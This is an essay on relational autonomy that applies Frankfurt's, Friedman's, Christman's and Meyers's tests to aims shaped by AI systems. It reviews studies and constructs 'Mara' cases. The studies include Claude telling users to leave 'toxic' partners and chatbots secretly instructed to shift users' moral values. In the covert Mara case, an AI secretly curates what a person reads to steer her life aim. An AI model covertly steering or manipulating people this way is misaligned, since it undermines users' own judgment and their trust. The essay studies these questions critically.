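# Judging whether aims shaped by AI are a person's own: procedural and substantive tests of relational autonomy

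## What it means for an aim to be one's own

In moral and political philosophy, autonomy means governing oneself by acting on aims and values that are one's own. Relational autonomy is a family of views, developed mostly by feminist philosophers, on which a person's social relations shape her autonomy or are part of it. Proponents agree that people get their aims from one another, but disagree about which of those aims are still a person's own. A doctor faces this question when a patient refuses treatment for reasons that sound like her husband's, and so does anyone deciding whether an aim that came out of long conversations with an AI system is really the user's.

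John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), sorts the usual requirements for self-government into competency conditions, which concern capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires that move a person are in some sense her own. Someone can meet the first without meeting the second. If a hypnotist gave a clear-headed woman an aim, she might pursue it with great skill, but most people would hesitate to call it her own. Christman also distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which concerns whether someone can act as she wants. For example, a prisoner's longing to see the sea may be entirely her own even though she cannot go there.

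Autonomy protects people from others who would overrule them for their own good, and on some views moral and legal responsibility depends on it. Christman concludes that basic autonomy, as opposed to autonomy as an ideal, must be something most adults have, setting aside those with debilitating pathologies and those who live under oppressive conditions. A test that nearly everyone fails is therefore probably not a test of basic autonomy.

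If an aim were a person's own only when it came from her and not from outside, nobody would have aims of their own, because people form their aims from what they learn from others. Annette Baier called human beings "second persons", heirs to the people who formed and cared for them. Someone who wants to be a nurse probably met the idea through a nurse. Her family taught her what counts as useful work, and if she asks whether nursing suits her, she uses standards that she also learned from other people.

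### What "relational" adds

Early feminist writers distrusted the idea of autonomy because they thought it glorified the self-made man who needs no one and pictured people as abstract reasoners without ties. Many of them saw the same picture of people in John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents, social status or idea of a good life. Later feminists took autonomy back because they needed it to describe a particular harm. Without the concept, they could not ask the question Veltman and Piper (2014) pose in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, which is whether women can freely or authentically accept conditions that support their own oppression.

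The word "relational" can have a weaker or a stronger sense. Natalie Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, notes that it may simply mean that autonomy doesn't require self-sufficiency, so a person can be autonomous while valuing family and friends and relying on them. It may also mean that persons are by nature part of a particular society and history, and are formed partly by class, race and gender.

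The stronger claim leaves open how relations matter to autonomy, and theorists give two kinds of account. On a causal account, relations help or harm a capacity that can be described without mentioning them. This fits Jennifer Nedelsky's remark that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones, not isolation, enable people to be autonomous. It also fits the observation that an upbringing can stunt the ability to reflect. On a constitutive account, the relations or social conditions are part of the definition of autonomy. Susan Brison, for example, holds that a choice is autonomous only if the person has a wide enough range of significant options.

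Suppose two women reflect equally well, but one lives where marriage is the only livelihood open to her. A causal theorist can call both autonomous if the second woman's capacity to reflect has survived her circumstances, but Brison cannot, because her account is constitutive. When judging an aim under a causal account, a bad social history is a reason to look for damage that may or may not be there, whereas under a constitutive account the lack of a required social condition is enough to show that the aim is not the person's own.

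### Procedural and substantive accounts

Theorists also disagree about what to examine when deciding whether an aim is someone's own. On a **procedural account**, also called content-neutral, an aim is autonomous if the person formed it or holds it in the right way, whatever its content. The same test applies whether she wants to enter a convent or run a bank. On the best-known procedural account, Harry Frankfurt's, a person acts autonomously when she identifies wholeheartedly with the desire that moves her, meaning that she wants something and also wants that desire to be the one she acts on.

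Much of the appeal of content-neutrality is that it distinguishes governing oneself from governing oneself well. People can govern themselves badly, so a bystander who thinks an aim foolish has not shown that it isn't the person's own. Content-neutrality also allows people to be autonomous when their religion or culture gives them aims that liberal philosophers would not choose.

**Strong substantive accounts** give up that neutrality. They hold that some aims cannot be autonomous because of their content, however carefully the person reflected in forming them. The usual example is a preference for slavery or subservience.

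**Weak substantive accounts** leave the content of aims open but require something value-laden of the person, such as self-respect or the ability to judge norms. Paul Benson's version requires a sense of one's own worthiness to act, which means the person must regard herself as competent to answer for what she does when others hold her to standards she recognises. She may aim at almost anything, including things that are bad for her. But if she loses her sense of worth, she is not autonomous even if she reasons well.

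Some accounts are hard to classify as procedural or substantive. Diana Meyers describes her account as value-neutral because an autonomous person may adopt any plan of life. But she also thinks nobody can exercise the skills of self-discovery and self-direction without self-respect, so one can class her view as weakly substantive. The procedural/substantive division also doesn't match the causal/constitutive one. Procedural theorists are mostly causal theorists, but Andrea Westlund combines a content-neutral test with the constitutive claim that autonomy consists partly in a disposition to answer other people's criticisms of one's commitments. In Stoljar's classification, all strong substantive accounts are constitutive, because they require a person's aims to match something outside her own psychology.

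### One aim or a whole life

Judgments of autonomy also differ in scope. They can concern a single choice, desire or aim (local autonomy), or a person or her life as a whole (global autonomy). Christman's addicted smoker may govern herself well in general but be helpless about cigarettes. Meyers describes the reverse case, in which girls' upbringing leaves them able to reason well about particular decisions but narrows the lives they can see as possible, so that marriage and motherhood rule out a career before they begin to deliberate.

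A test of whether an aim is a person's own is local, in that it judges a single aim rather than whether the person's life as a whole is autonomous. The two judgments can differ when an aim is large enough to organise a life. Someone might knowingly choose, for her own reasons, a life in which other people will make most of her choices.

### The Deferential Wife

The example theorists most often use to compare these accounts comes from Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and self-respect* (1991), first published in *Women's Liberation*, a 1973 special issue of the philosophy journal *The Monist*. Hill asks whether servility can be a moral fault when a person sacrifices only her own interests.

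Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is a woman who devotes herself entirely to serving her husband. She wears the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants to see and has sex whenever he wants to. She willingly moves to a new city so that he can take a more attractive job, and considers her own friendships and her preferences about where to live insignificant by comparison. She seldom develops values or interests of her own, and any that she does develop matter less to her than his.

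Hill rules out the easy explanations for the wife's conduct. She loves her husband, but love alone does not account for it. She is happy, but she does not serve him in order to be happy, and she has not bargained for him to defer to her on other matters. She also knows about feminism. In the passage quoted in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry 2020), she readily agrees that women are the mental and physical equals of men, if not their superiors. She believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and much of her happiness comes from believing that she fills the role well. By her own account, nobody violates her rights, since she takes pleasure and pride in looking after her husband.

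Hill himself diagnosed a failure of self-respect. Looking back on such cases in *Self-respect reconsidered* (1991), he describes one form of this failure as not appreciating one's equal basic rights, either because a person does not know she has them or because she values them too little.

Philosophers of autonomy stipulate that the deferential wife isn't deferring just because her other options are worse. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, asks readers to assume that she faces neither violence nor a ruinous divorce. He concedes that this is unrealistic, since many women enter unequal relationships because the alternatives are worse. But a woman who defers grudgingly to keep a home is constrained by her circumstances, much like a mugger's victim. Excluding such cases isolates internalized oppression, in which a person accepts as true, and acts on, norms that subordinate her own group.

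A procedural theorist who follows Frankfurt has to call the wife's aim of serving her husband autonomous if she identifies with it wholeheartedly, as she seems to in Hill's description. A strong substantive theorist denies that it is autonomous because the aim is subservience, which for Hill fails to treat oneself as a moral equal and for Susan Babbitt goes against the wife's objective interests. On Benson's weak substantive account, her autonomy depends on whether she still regards herself as worthy to be the author of her own conduct. If a lifetime of deferring has worn away that sense of worth, she lacks autonomy, however well she reasons.

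Many readers feel sure that something is wrong with the deferential wife's autonomy, and Stoljar uses that reaction to argue against procedural accounts. Explaining what is wrong is harder, and Garnett presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If self-government means government by one's self, the wife may still govern herself, because her deference may be part of her deepest self. She may have acquired it through the same education and socialisation that give everyone their deepest values, and human psychology is too plastic for a theorist to rule out in advance that a real self could contain it. If instead false or degrading values defeat autonomy directly, whether or not they are part of the self, the theorist must explain why being wrong about what matters amounts to failing to govern oneself. Someone convinced that she ought to sell herself into servitude tomorrow may not govern herself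 for long, but that alone is no reason to think she fails to govern herself today.

Garnett's solution is based on how the wife reasons. She treats the fact that her husband wants something as a weighty reason in itself, whatever that thing is. If he had wanted other guests, she would have had just as strong a reason to invite them. This puts her under another person's rule even though nobody coerces her. Garnett thinks her choice of such a marriage may still be fully autonomous, but the life she chooses contains less autonomy than it might.

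Garnett contrasts her with a patient who follows a doctor's advice. The patient defers to the doctor's judgment about her health, not to the doctor's wishes. If she discovered that the doctor wanted to harm her and had recommended a medicine out of spite, she would instead take the one the doctor believed best. Garnett does not claim that deference to judgment is always harmless, and he leaves open when it undermines autonomy. That gap matters for AI advisers, because a person who relies on one would usually be relying on its judgment, not trying to please it.

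Marina Oshana would judge the wife's autonomy by her social position. In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Oshana denies that command over one's motives is enough for autonomy. A person must also have the actual power and authority to direct the matters that shape her life, and a contented serf lacks these because the lord of the manor controls the serf's daily affairs. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection, Oshana extends the point to hotel maids and waitresses whose insecure, badly paid work puts them within other people's control. A person's social roles and relations decide whether she is autonomous, "whatever her choices are for". This may well be the right way to judge whether someone's life is autonomous, but it gives no test of whether an aim is her own. Two people could hold the same aim, for the same reasons and with the same history of reflection, and Oshana could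 find one person autonomous and the other not because of who controls their wages.

The three remaining tests (procedural, strong substantive and weak substantive) can also be applied to a newer kind of case. Like oppressive norms, an AI system can give someone an aim, by suggesting it, arguing for it and answering her doubts until she holds it as firmly as the wife holds hers. Suppose the system is well-meaning, in that it tries to benefit her but may be mistaken about how. Norms of femininity influence a girl from childhood, through almost everyone she meets, and they benefit one group at the expense of another. The AI system, by contrast, may first influence her when she is an adult with settled values, and what it recommends may be good for her. Yet all the features that made Hill's case hard can recur: the aim came from outside, nobody forced it on her, and she is glad to have it.

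Which tests of autonomy distinguish an aim shaped by oppression from one shaped by honest help, and should they? One might think they should, because oppression wrongs the person it shapes and honest help does not. One might equally think that an aim can fail to be a person's own however well others treated her as she formed it.

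## Describing the case: how AI systems shape what people aim for

The three tests depend on different facts about a person, so anyone judging an aim should collect those facts before applying a test. A judge needs to know:

- how the person came to have the aim, including who suggested it and whether she knew that anyone was trying to influence her
- what the aim is
- what she thinks of her own judgment
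- what else she could have aimed for, and whether she knew about it
- whether she could drop the aim if she came to doubt it

Procedural accounts depend most on how a person came to have an aim, strong substantive accounts on what the aim is, and Benson's weak substantive account on the person's opinion of her own judgment. Brison treats a lack of alternatives as enough to deny autonomy. Other theorists treat it only as evidence, because a woman who has never heard of another way to live can't have compared it with her own. The ability to drop an aim is also only evidence. Someone who would keep an aim whatever she learned may be keeping it out of habit, but a mother who could not stop wanting to protect her child is no less autonomous for that.

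People can usually report their aims and the options they considered, but they are less reliable about what influenced them. When the influence was an AI system, there may be a transcript of what the system said and how the person answered. Childhood influences leave no comparable record. Even so, the transcript does not show what the person valued beforehand.

### What transcripts show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, made the first large-scale study of how conversations with an AI assistant might undermine people's control over their beliefs, values and actions. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant material, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest on a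 four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a validation sample, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, so it could still have mistaken a moderate case for a severe one.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. An AI system can disempower her by distorting any of these. Anthropic's summary of the research illustrates all three with a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give her false ideas about her suitability for other work (reality distortion). She might start to put job titles and pay above the creative fulfilment she actually cares about (value judgment distortion). Or she might send a Claude-drafted cover letter that stresses qualifications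 she isn't sure of and leaves out what motivates her (action distortion).

Value judgment distortion bears most directly on aims. The researchers could not see what users really valued, so they measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could produce it. They looked for users handing moral questions over to Claude. They rated a conversation mild if the user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion on values, and moderate if Claude became the arbiter of right and wrong, for example by telling users whether they were good people. They rated it severe if the user systematically left moral judgment to Claude.

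Anthropic reports severe potential for value judgment distortion in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, though the paper itself gives only a range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Severe potential for reality distortion was more common, at about 1 in 1,300, and severe potential for action distortion was rarer, at about 1 in 6,000. Moderate potential for value judgment distortion was ten times as common as severe, at about 1 in 210.

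Rates were much higher where people talked about their own lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. In the severe cases about romantic relationships, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. Nearly all the users in the value judgment cases had asked for these verdicts, and few pushed back. Someone looking only for manipulation would find little here, because the users gave up their judgment willingly.

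The researchers also looked for distortion that had actually happened, and found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations, or 180 per million. Typically, a user had sent a lover or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached, and then regretted it. The study's summaries of these conversations give illustrative phrases, not users' exact words, such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A person who talks like this is disowning what she did, which is the kind of reaction that some procedural theorists treat as decisive, although these users were disowning messages rather than aims. Sharma and colleagues detected no case in the 1.5 million conversations where a user's value judgments had demonstrably become distorted. Such cases would be hard to detect, because someone whose values had changed would probably judge the change by her new values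 and see nothing to regret.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, for every kind of distortion. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually become distorted, partly because those signs included expressions of regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, but the pattern is a reason not to treat someone's satisfaction with a conversation as evidence that the resulting aim is their own.

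The figure of 476 per million counts conversations with the potential to disempower a user, so it does not measure how many people have aims that are not their own. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether she disempowers the patient depends on how she acts. They also examined each conversation separately, so they would miss an aim that formed gradually over many conversations, or regret that a user felt later and never mentioned to Claude.

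The study by Sharma and colleagues also can't help decide between procedural and strong substantive theories, because its definition of disempowerment sets no limits on what a person may value. Sharma and colleagues compare a person's judgments and actions with the values she already has, and they do not count deference as disempowering in itself. Suppose Hill's deferential wife asked Claude how to serve her husband better and received accurate, useful advice. Her actions would match her values, so she would not be disempowered by this definition. Strong substantive theorists would object that the values themselves are the problem.

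### Experiments on advice, values and goals

Unlike transcripts, experiments can show whether an AI system caused a change in someone, because the researchers decide at random who talks to the system and about what.

Many people say they act on AI advice about their lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the main group said they had followed the model's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group. Participants were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Following advice does not amount to adopting an aim, since someone can take a suggestion about sleep without changing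 what she wants from life.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that advice had no statistically significant effect on decisions about real money. Participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first talked to ChatGPT-5.5 gave the charity £25.80 on average, those who talked to another participant gave £28.30, and those who talked to nobody gave £30.40. Yet participants rated the AI advisers as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones.

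The chatbot may have had little effect because it put little pressure on people. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers simply asked the model for a decision, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues conclude that in conversation it adapted to the views of the people it advised. Their result shows that people can trust an adviser without changing what they do, but it provides little evidence about a system that keeps arguing for one recommendation over several months.

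An AI system can also affect people's values without recommending anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner liked the current city. For one dilemma, 150 of them first spent up to ten minutes talking it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma.

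In a questionnaire immediately afterwards, the people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The effects were small to medium, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. The conversations had probably changed which values were on people's minds rather than their long-term values. But a large decision made during those few minutes could still affect someone for years.

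A chatbot with a hidden purpose had longer-lasting effects in a small experiment by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people rated, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed half of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For the other half, they discussed non-moral matters with a neutral chatbot.

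When the first chatbot pushed for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings did not change after the neutral conversations. Only 47 people returned for the follow-up, and the figures for stricter judgments come from 26 of them. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the influence. That inference is weak, because someone can notice that a companion is arguing for something and still like him.

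In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents with hidden, harmful purposes. In hypothetical emotional situations, such as a personal conflict, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to a manipulative agent, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral one. About 86% found the manipulative agent helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral agent. If hidden steering works for harmful ends, it may well also work for a well-meaning system that steers people towards good ones.

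All these effects followed a single session. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer to ordinary use by having 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Some used a model that had access to their earlier sessions or to survey information about them, and others used a model with neither. Repeated use had more effect than this personal information on how competent and useful people found the model and how close they felt to it. An AI adviser may gain influence mostly through daily use, though the study was too short to show what would happen over months.

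The experiment that deals most directly with aims suggests the opposite. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 people to reflect on their past year. In half of the conditions, participants then wrote three goals for themselves. In the other half, a language model wrote the goals from each participant's reflection. The model's goals scored much higher on a standard checklist for well-formed goals, but participants felt these goals were less their own and were less committed to them. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those who received the model's.

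These people did not simply absorb the aims an AI system gave them. But Chi and colleagues measured the feeling that a goal is one's own, which is different from autonomy. Hill's deferential wife presumably feels strongly that serving her husband is her own goal. According to the research on ownership that Chi and colleagues draw on, this feeling comes from controlling something, investing oneself in it and knowing it well. An AI system that led someone to do the thinking herself might therefore produce the feeling as easily as one that did not intervene.

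### Four versions of Mara's aim

None of these experiments followed a person while an AI system shaped the main aim of her life. Constructed cases can fill the gap, because a writer can stipulate every fact needed to judge them. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a world in which technology has made human effort unnecessary, so that people may need someone or something to give them purposes. Mara is in that position on a small scale. She does not need to work, and a well-meaning AI system shapes her main aim. In all four versions of her case, she is glad to have the aim, and nobody threatens her or pays her to adopt it.

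In the open case, the system offers Mara several projects, including restoring a drained wetland near her home, teaching adults to read and learning to build violins. It recommends the wetland as the best fit for her and gives its reasons. She visits the site, disputes some of the reasons and weighs the projects for months before choosing the wetland.

In the covert case, the system has also concluded that restoring the wetland would suit Mara, but it doesn't tell her. It adds essays about marshes and migrating birds to her daily reading and arranges for her to meet an ecologist and some volunteers. Everything she reads is true, and the people she meets are sincere. After some months she wants to restore the wetland and believes she came upon the idea by herself. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes a similar possibility, in which future AI assistants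 pick both a person's date and the outfit she wears to it. Since Mara has done the reading and thinking herself, her aim probably feels as much her own as it does in the open case. That doesn't determine how she would react if she found out, since some people would be amused and others would feel used.

In the deferential case, the system recommends the wetland as openly as in the open case and gives the same reasons, but Mara doesn't weigh them. She adopts the aim because she thinks her own view of what is worth doing doesn't count. Nothing the system told her gave her this opinion of herself. She would have taken up violin making if the system had recommended that instead. Garnett's patient doesn't need her doctor to tell her that health is worth having, but Mara relies on the system even for judgments of that kind. She resembles the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who left moral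 judgment to Claude. Some developers have written rules to discourage this kind of reliance.

In the oppressive case, Mara already has her own projects, painting and helping to run a small theatre. The system argues, openly and in good faith, that a woman's worth lies in serving her family and that she would be happier living that way. A well-meaning system could make this mistake, since AI advice can be biased by gender. Mara raises objections, but the system answers them and persuades her. She gives up painting and the theatre to look after her husband and children. Her new aim resembles that of the wife in Hill's example.

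| | Open | Covert | Deferential | Oppressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How she came to have the aim | The system suggests it openly and she weighs it for months | The system secretly arranges her reading and company | The system suggests it openly and she accepts at once | The system argues for it openly until she agrees |
| What the aim is | Restoring a wetland | Restoring a wetland | Restoring a wetland | Serving her family |
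| Her view of her own judgment | She trusts it | She trusts it | She thinks it does not count | She trusts it, but measures her worth by her service |
| Her alternatives | Several, and she considers them | The same ones, but the system draws her attention to only one | Several, but she considers none | Her old projects, which she now thinks matter less than service |
| Whether she could drop the aim | Yes, for reasons of her own | Yes, though the system might steer her back | Only if the system advised it | Yes, but she would feel that she had failed as a woman |

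The three wetland cases have the same aim, so a test that separates them must do so because of how Mara came to have it or how she holds it. For instance, if a test passes the open case and fails the covert one, the reason is the hidden steering or its effect on her thinking. The oppressive case is harder to compare with the others because Mara not only has a different aim but has also given up projects she cared about and changed how she measures her own worth. A test might fail the case for any of these reasons.

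## Testing whether the person endorses the aim on reflection

Mara is glad to have her aim in all four versions of her case, so we can't use her gladness to tell which versions make the aim her own. Procedural theorists look instead at the attitude she takes toward the aim when she reflects on it, or would take if she did. They disagree about whether she must actually reflect, how well she must do it, and whether she must consider where the aim came from.

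### Frankfurt's wholehearted identification

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, begins with people's ability to step back from their desires and form attitudes towards them. In his view, a desire does not by itself give anyone a reason to act. A person can identify with it, which gives it some place among her priorities, or disown it, which gives it none. Frankfurt imagines feeling a sudden urge to kill his beloved son. Because he recoils from the urge, killing his son is not one of his goals, and he doesn't have even a weak reason to do it.

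A judge could apply his test in three steps:

1. Find the desire that moves the person when she pursues the aim.
2. Find out whether she wants that desire to move her.
3. Look for conflict between the desire and her other attitudes towards her own motives. If there is none, she is wholehearted and the aim is her own.

For Frankfurt, a person can identify with a desire without being enthusiastic about it. He thinks people accept most of what they find in themselves without noticing, and he counts even acceptance "in weary resignation" as identification. He also thinks the origin of a desire doesn't matter. In his view, people make an attitude their own by taking responsibility for it now, whatever caused it, whereas Aristotle held that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them. Frankfurt allows that outside causes, or even blind chance, might produce the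 inner harmony he is looking for.

The test is so undemanding that even an idle wish to flick away a crumb can pass it. People usually care about an aim that organises their life. For Frankfurt, someone who cares about a goal also wants to go on wanting it, and would try to revive the desire if it began to fade. With an aim as large as Mara's, a judge should also check for this kind of caring.

Critics object that a person would pass this test even if a hypnotist had implanted both her desire and her approval of it. Frankfurt's remarks about outside causes suggest that he would accept this result, but most people find it hard to believe. The test may also lead to a regress. If approval makes a desire one's own, something must make the approval one's own, and appealing to a higher approval raises the same problem again.

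### Friedman's reflective endorsement

Marilyn Friedman holds that a person acts autonomously when she acts on desires that she has endorsed on reflection and that express what she most deeply cares about. Stoljar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this reflection may end in wholehearted commitment, half-hearted commitment or repudiation. It need not be conscious, and it can involve feelings.

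Friedman sets a very low threshold for autonomy. In *Autonomy, Gender, and Politics*, a review of Friedman's book, Mackenzie quotes Friedman as holding that "practically any self-reflective reaffirmation will do". Above this threshold, autonomy comes in degrees, because upbringing and education affect how well people reflect.

Friedman applies this test to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Her choice is less likely to reflect what she really cares about because she lives under coercion, but Friedman thinks it still can. If it does, she meets the threshold for autonomy, though Friedman regards her as less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

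Meyers points out in her chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection that this ranking fits badly with content-neutrality, since two women who reflected equally well could have different degrees of autonomy because they reached different conclusions. Mackenzie notes that Friedman values autonomy partly because it helps people recognise norms that harm them, but someone whose reflection barely meets the threshold may never question those norms.

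### Christman's two historical tests

John Christman thinks anyone judging autonomy must also look at how the desire arose. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he grants that nobody is self-made. He asks whether the person resisted the desire's development when she attended to it or, if she never did, whether she would have resisted. Her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception, and it must not have been inhibited. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he extended the test from desires to values and character traits.

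By 2009 Christman had replaced resistance with alienation. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, reproduces the later conditions in full. A judge following them would:

1. check that the person is competent to form intentions on the basis of the aim and act on them
2. check that she can reflect critically on the aim and on her other motives
3. imagine her reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, with an adequate account of how it arose
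4. decide whether she would then feel and judge that the aim can't belong in a life story she accepts as her own
5. make sure that nothing distorts the reflection she is imagined as doing.

An aim can be a person's own even if she isn't proud of it. Christman thought requiring full approval was too demanding, since people have many traits that are plainly theirs but that they would not applaud. A person is alienated from a trait when she feels constrained by it and decidedly wants to be rid of it.

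Quante doubts that the new test is much of an improvement. If any estrangement counts as alienation, the test is about as demanding as full approval, but if only deep estrangement counts, it may be too easy to pass. Quante also thinks Christman reads Frankfurt too strictly, and Frankfurt's remark about weary resignation supports Quante on this. Christman and Frankfurt disagree less than they seem to about how much approval an aim needs, though they disagree sharply about whether its history matters.

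A person can wish that an aim had come about differently without being alienated from it. In his chapter for Veltman and Piper, Christman describes Abby, a runner who dreams of the Boston marathon until a car accident at 25 leaves her paralysed from the waist down. She despairs for a time, then returns to an old interest in writing and becomes an accomplished author of stories and poems. Abby would never have chosen the accident, but she does not want to be rid of her writing.

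### Meyers's autonomy competency

Diana Meyers examines the person's skills more than her attitude to any one desire. Autonomous people, in her view, use a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing themselves. She lists seven kinds in her chapter for Veltman and Piper:

- introspection, to notice and interpret one's own feelings
- communication, to benefit from other people's advice and knowledge
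- memory, to recall relevant experience, including other people's
- imagination, to picture different courses of action and ways one might be
- analysis and reasoning, to compare them
- self-nurturing, to keep one's balance and sense of worth after setbacks
- volition, to resist pressure to conform and to stick to one's goals.

For Meyers, the authentic self develops as the person uses these skills, rather than existing beforehand to be discovered. A judge would therefore need to know whether Mara has them and whether she used them in settling on her aim.

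Having the skills is not enough for autonomy, because a person can use them entirely to meet someone else's standards. Meyers imagines a woman who brings creativity and tenacity to raising perfect children or writing great novels, but never considers whether her life expresses her own desires and values. Meyers does not count her conduct as autonomous, though it may be admirable.

### Why leave the content of the aim out?

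People who reflect on their lives come to value very different things. Uma Narayan, whose work Stoljar discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a community of Sufi Pirzadi women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that these practices limit their education and movement and make them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty the practices express and their higher standing compared with other Muslim women. Someone who saw only the practices would not know that the women had weighed these benefits and drawbacks.

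Friedman also argues from respect that if content-neutral and substantive accounts are otherwise about equally convincing, theorists should prefer the neutral ones. Substantive accounts are more demanding, so she thinks they encourage people to see more of those around them as failures at being persons. Daventry replies that this argument works only if we can know whom it would be disrespectful to call non-autonomous before we know what autonomy is. Nobody rejects a moral theory merely because it disrespects the people it classes as immoral. Daventry's reply is convincing, so content-neutrality needs other support.

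The difference between governing oneself and governing oneself well provides better support. Someone who looked only at the content of Mara's aim would have to reach the same verdict in the deferential and open cases, even though in the deferential case she never considered whether she wanted to restore a wetland. Meyers warns that a theory tied to feminist values may lead us to condemn people who autonomously hold values that feminists now reject, and to celebrate people who hold the approved values without autonomy. Feminists have also changed their minds about which values to approve.

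Content-neutrality also guards against paternalism. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, argues that theorists who class certain ways of life as non-autonomous, whatever the person concludes, give others a pretext to interfere. For example, others could overrule a woman's choice on the grounds that it only expresses her oppression. Friedman wants professional caregivers to support whatever an abused woman decides, though she thinks legal action against the abuser should go ahead even if the woman won't cooperate.

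Mackenzie denies that a finding of reduced autonomy justifies interference. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, she argues that if social conditions have damaged someone's ability to govern herself, the right response is to reform those conditions and support her. This answer is good in principle, but it depends on the restraint of whoever makes the finding. A well-meaning AI system that decided Mara's love of painting was not really hers would have an excuse to steer her away from it.

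### The tests applied to Mara

| | Open | Covert | Deferential | Oppressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Passes | Passes | Passes, though she may not care about the wetland for itself | Passes if she is wholehearted about giving up her old projects |
| Friedman | Passes, to a high degree | Passes if the steering was not manipulation | Barely passes, if at all | Passes, but to a lower degree |
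| Christman 1991 | Passes | Passes if she would have let the steering continue | Probably passes | Passes if the system answered her objections and did not just wear her down |
| Christman 2009 | Passes | Passes if she could learn of the steering without disowning the aim | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Meyers | Passes | Passes in part | Fails | Depends on whether she did more than argue |

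In the **open case**, Mara spent months weighing the system's reasons, which is enough for her to pass every test. She should pass, since people get most of their aims from others.

In the **covert case**, Mara passes Frankfurt's test because she wants to restore the wetland and wants that desire to move her. It doesn't matter to Frankfurt that the system arranged her reading, but it may matter to Christman. If Mara would not mind learning how the system steered her, she passes both of his tests. If she would mind, the tests can give different results. She might have stopped the steering had she noticed it in the first week, in which case she fails the 1991 test. But by the time she finds out, she may love the marsh so much that she resents the system without wanting to give up the project. She would then pass the 2009 test, as Abby does.

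The 2009 test seems to give the better verdict on whether the aim is Mara's now, but it also has the worrying implication that a system can make up for secretly steering someone by steering her well. The longer Mara lives with the aim, the more of her life story it fills and the harder it will be for her to disown. Friedman would exclude endorsement that results from manipulation, so her verdict depends on whether arranging true essays and sincere company counts as manipulating Mara. For Meyers, Mara did use her own skills, but the system gave her imagination only one project to work on.

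The tests' results differ most in the **deferential case**. Mara has no inner conflict, so she passes Frankfurt's test. But she would switch to violins if the system recommended them, and she probably wouldn't then try to keep her desire for the wetland alive. By Frankfurt's own account of caring, she may care about following the system's advice, and about the wetland only as a means of doing so. She probably passes Christman's tests as well, since she knows exactly how she came by the aim and doesn't object. She clearly fails only Meyers's test, because she did not consult her feelings, imagine the alternatives or compare them.

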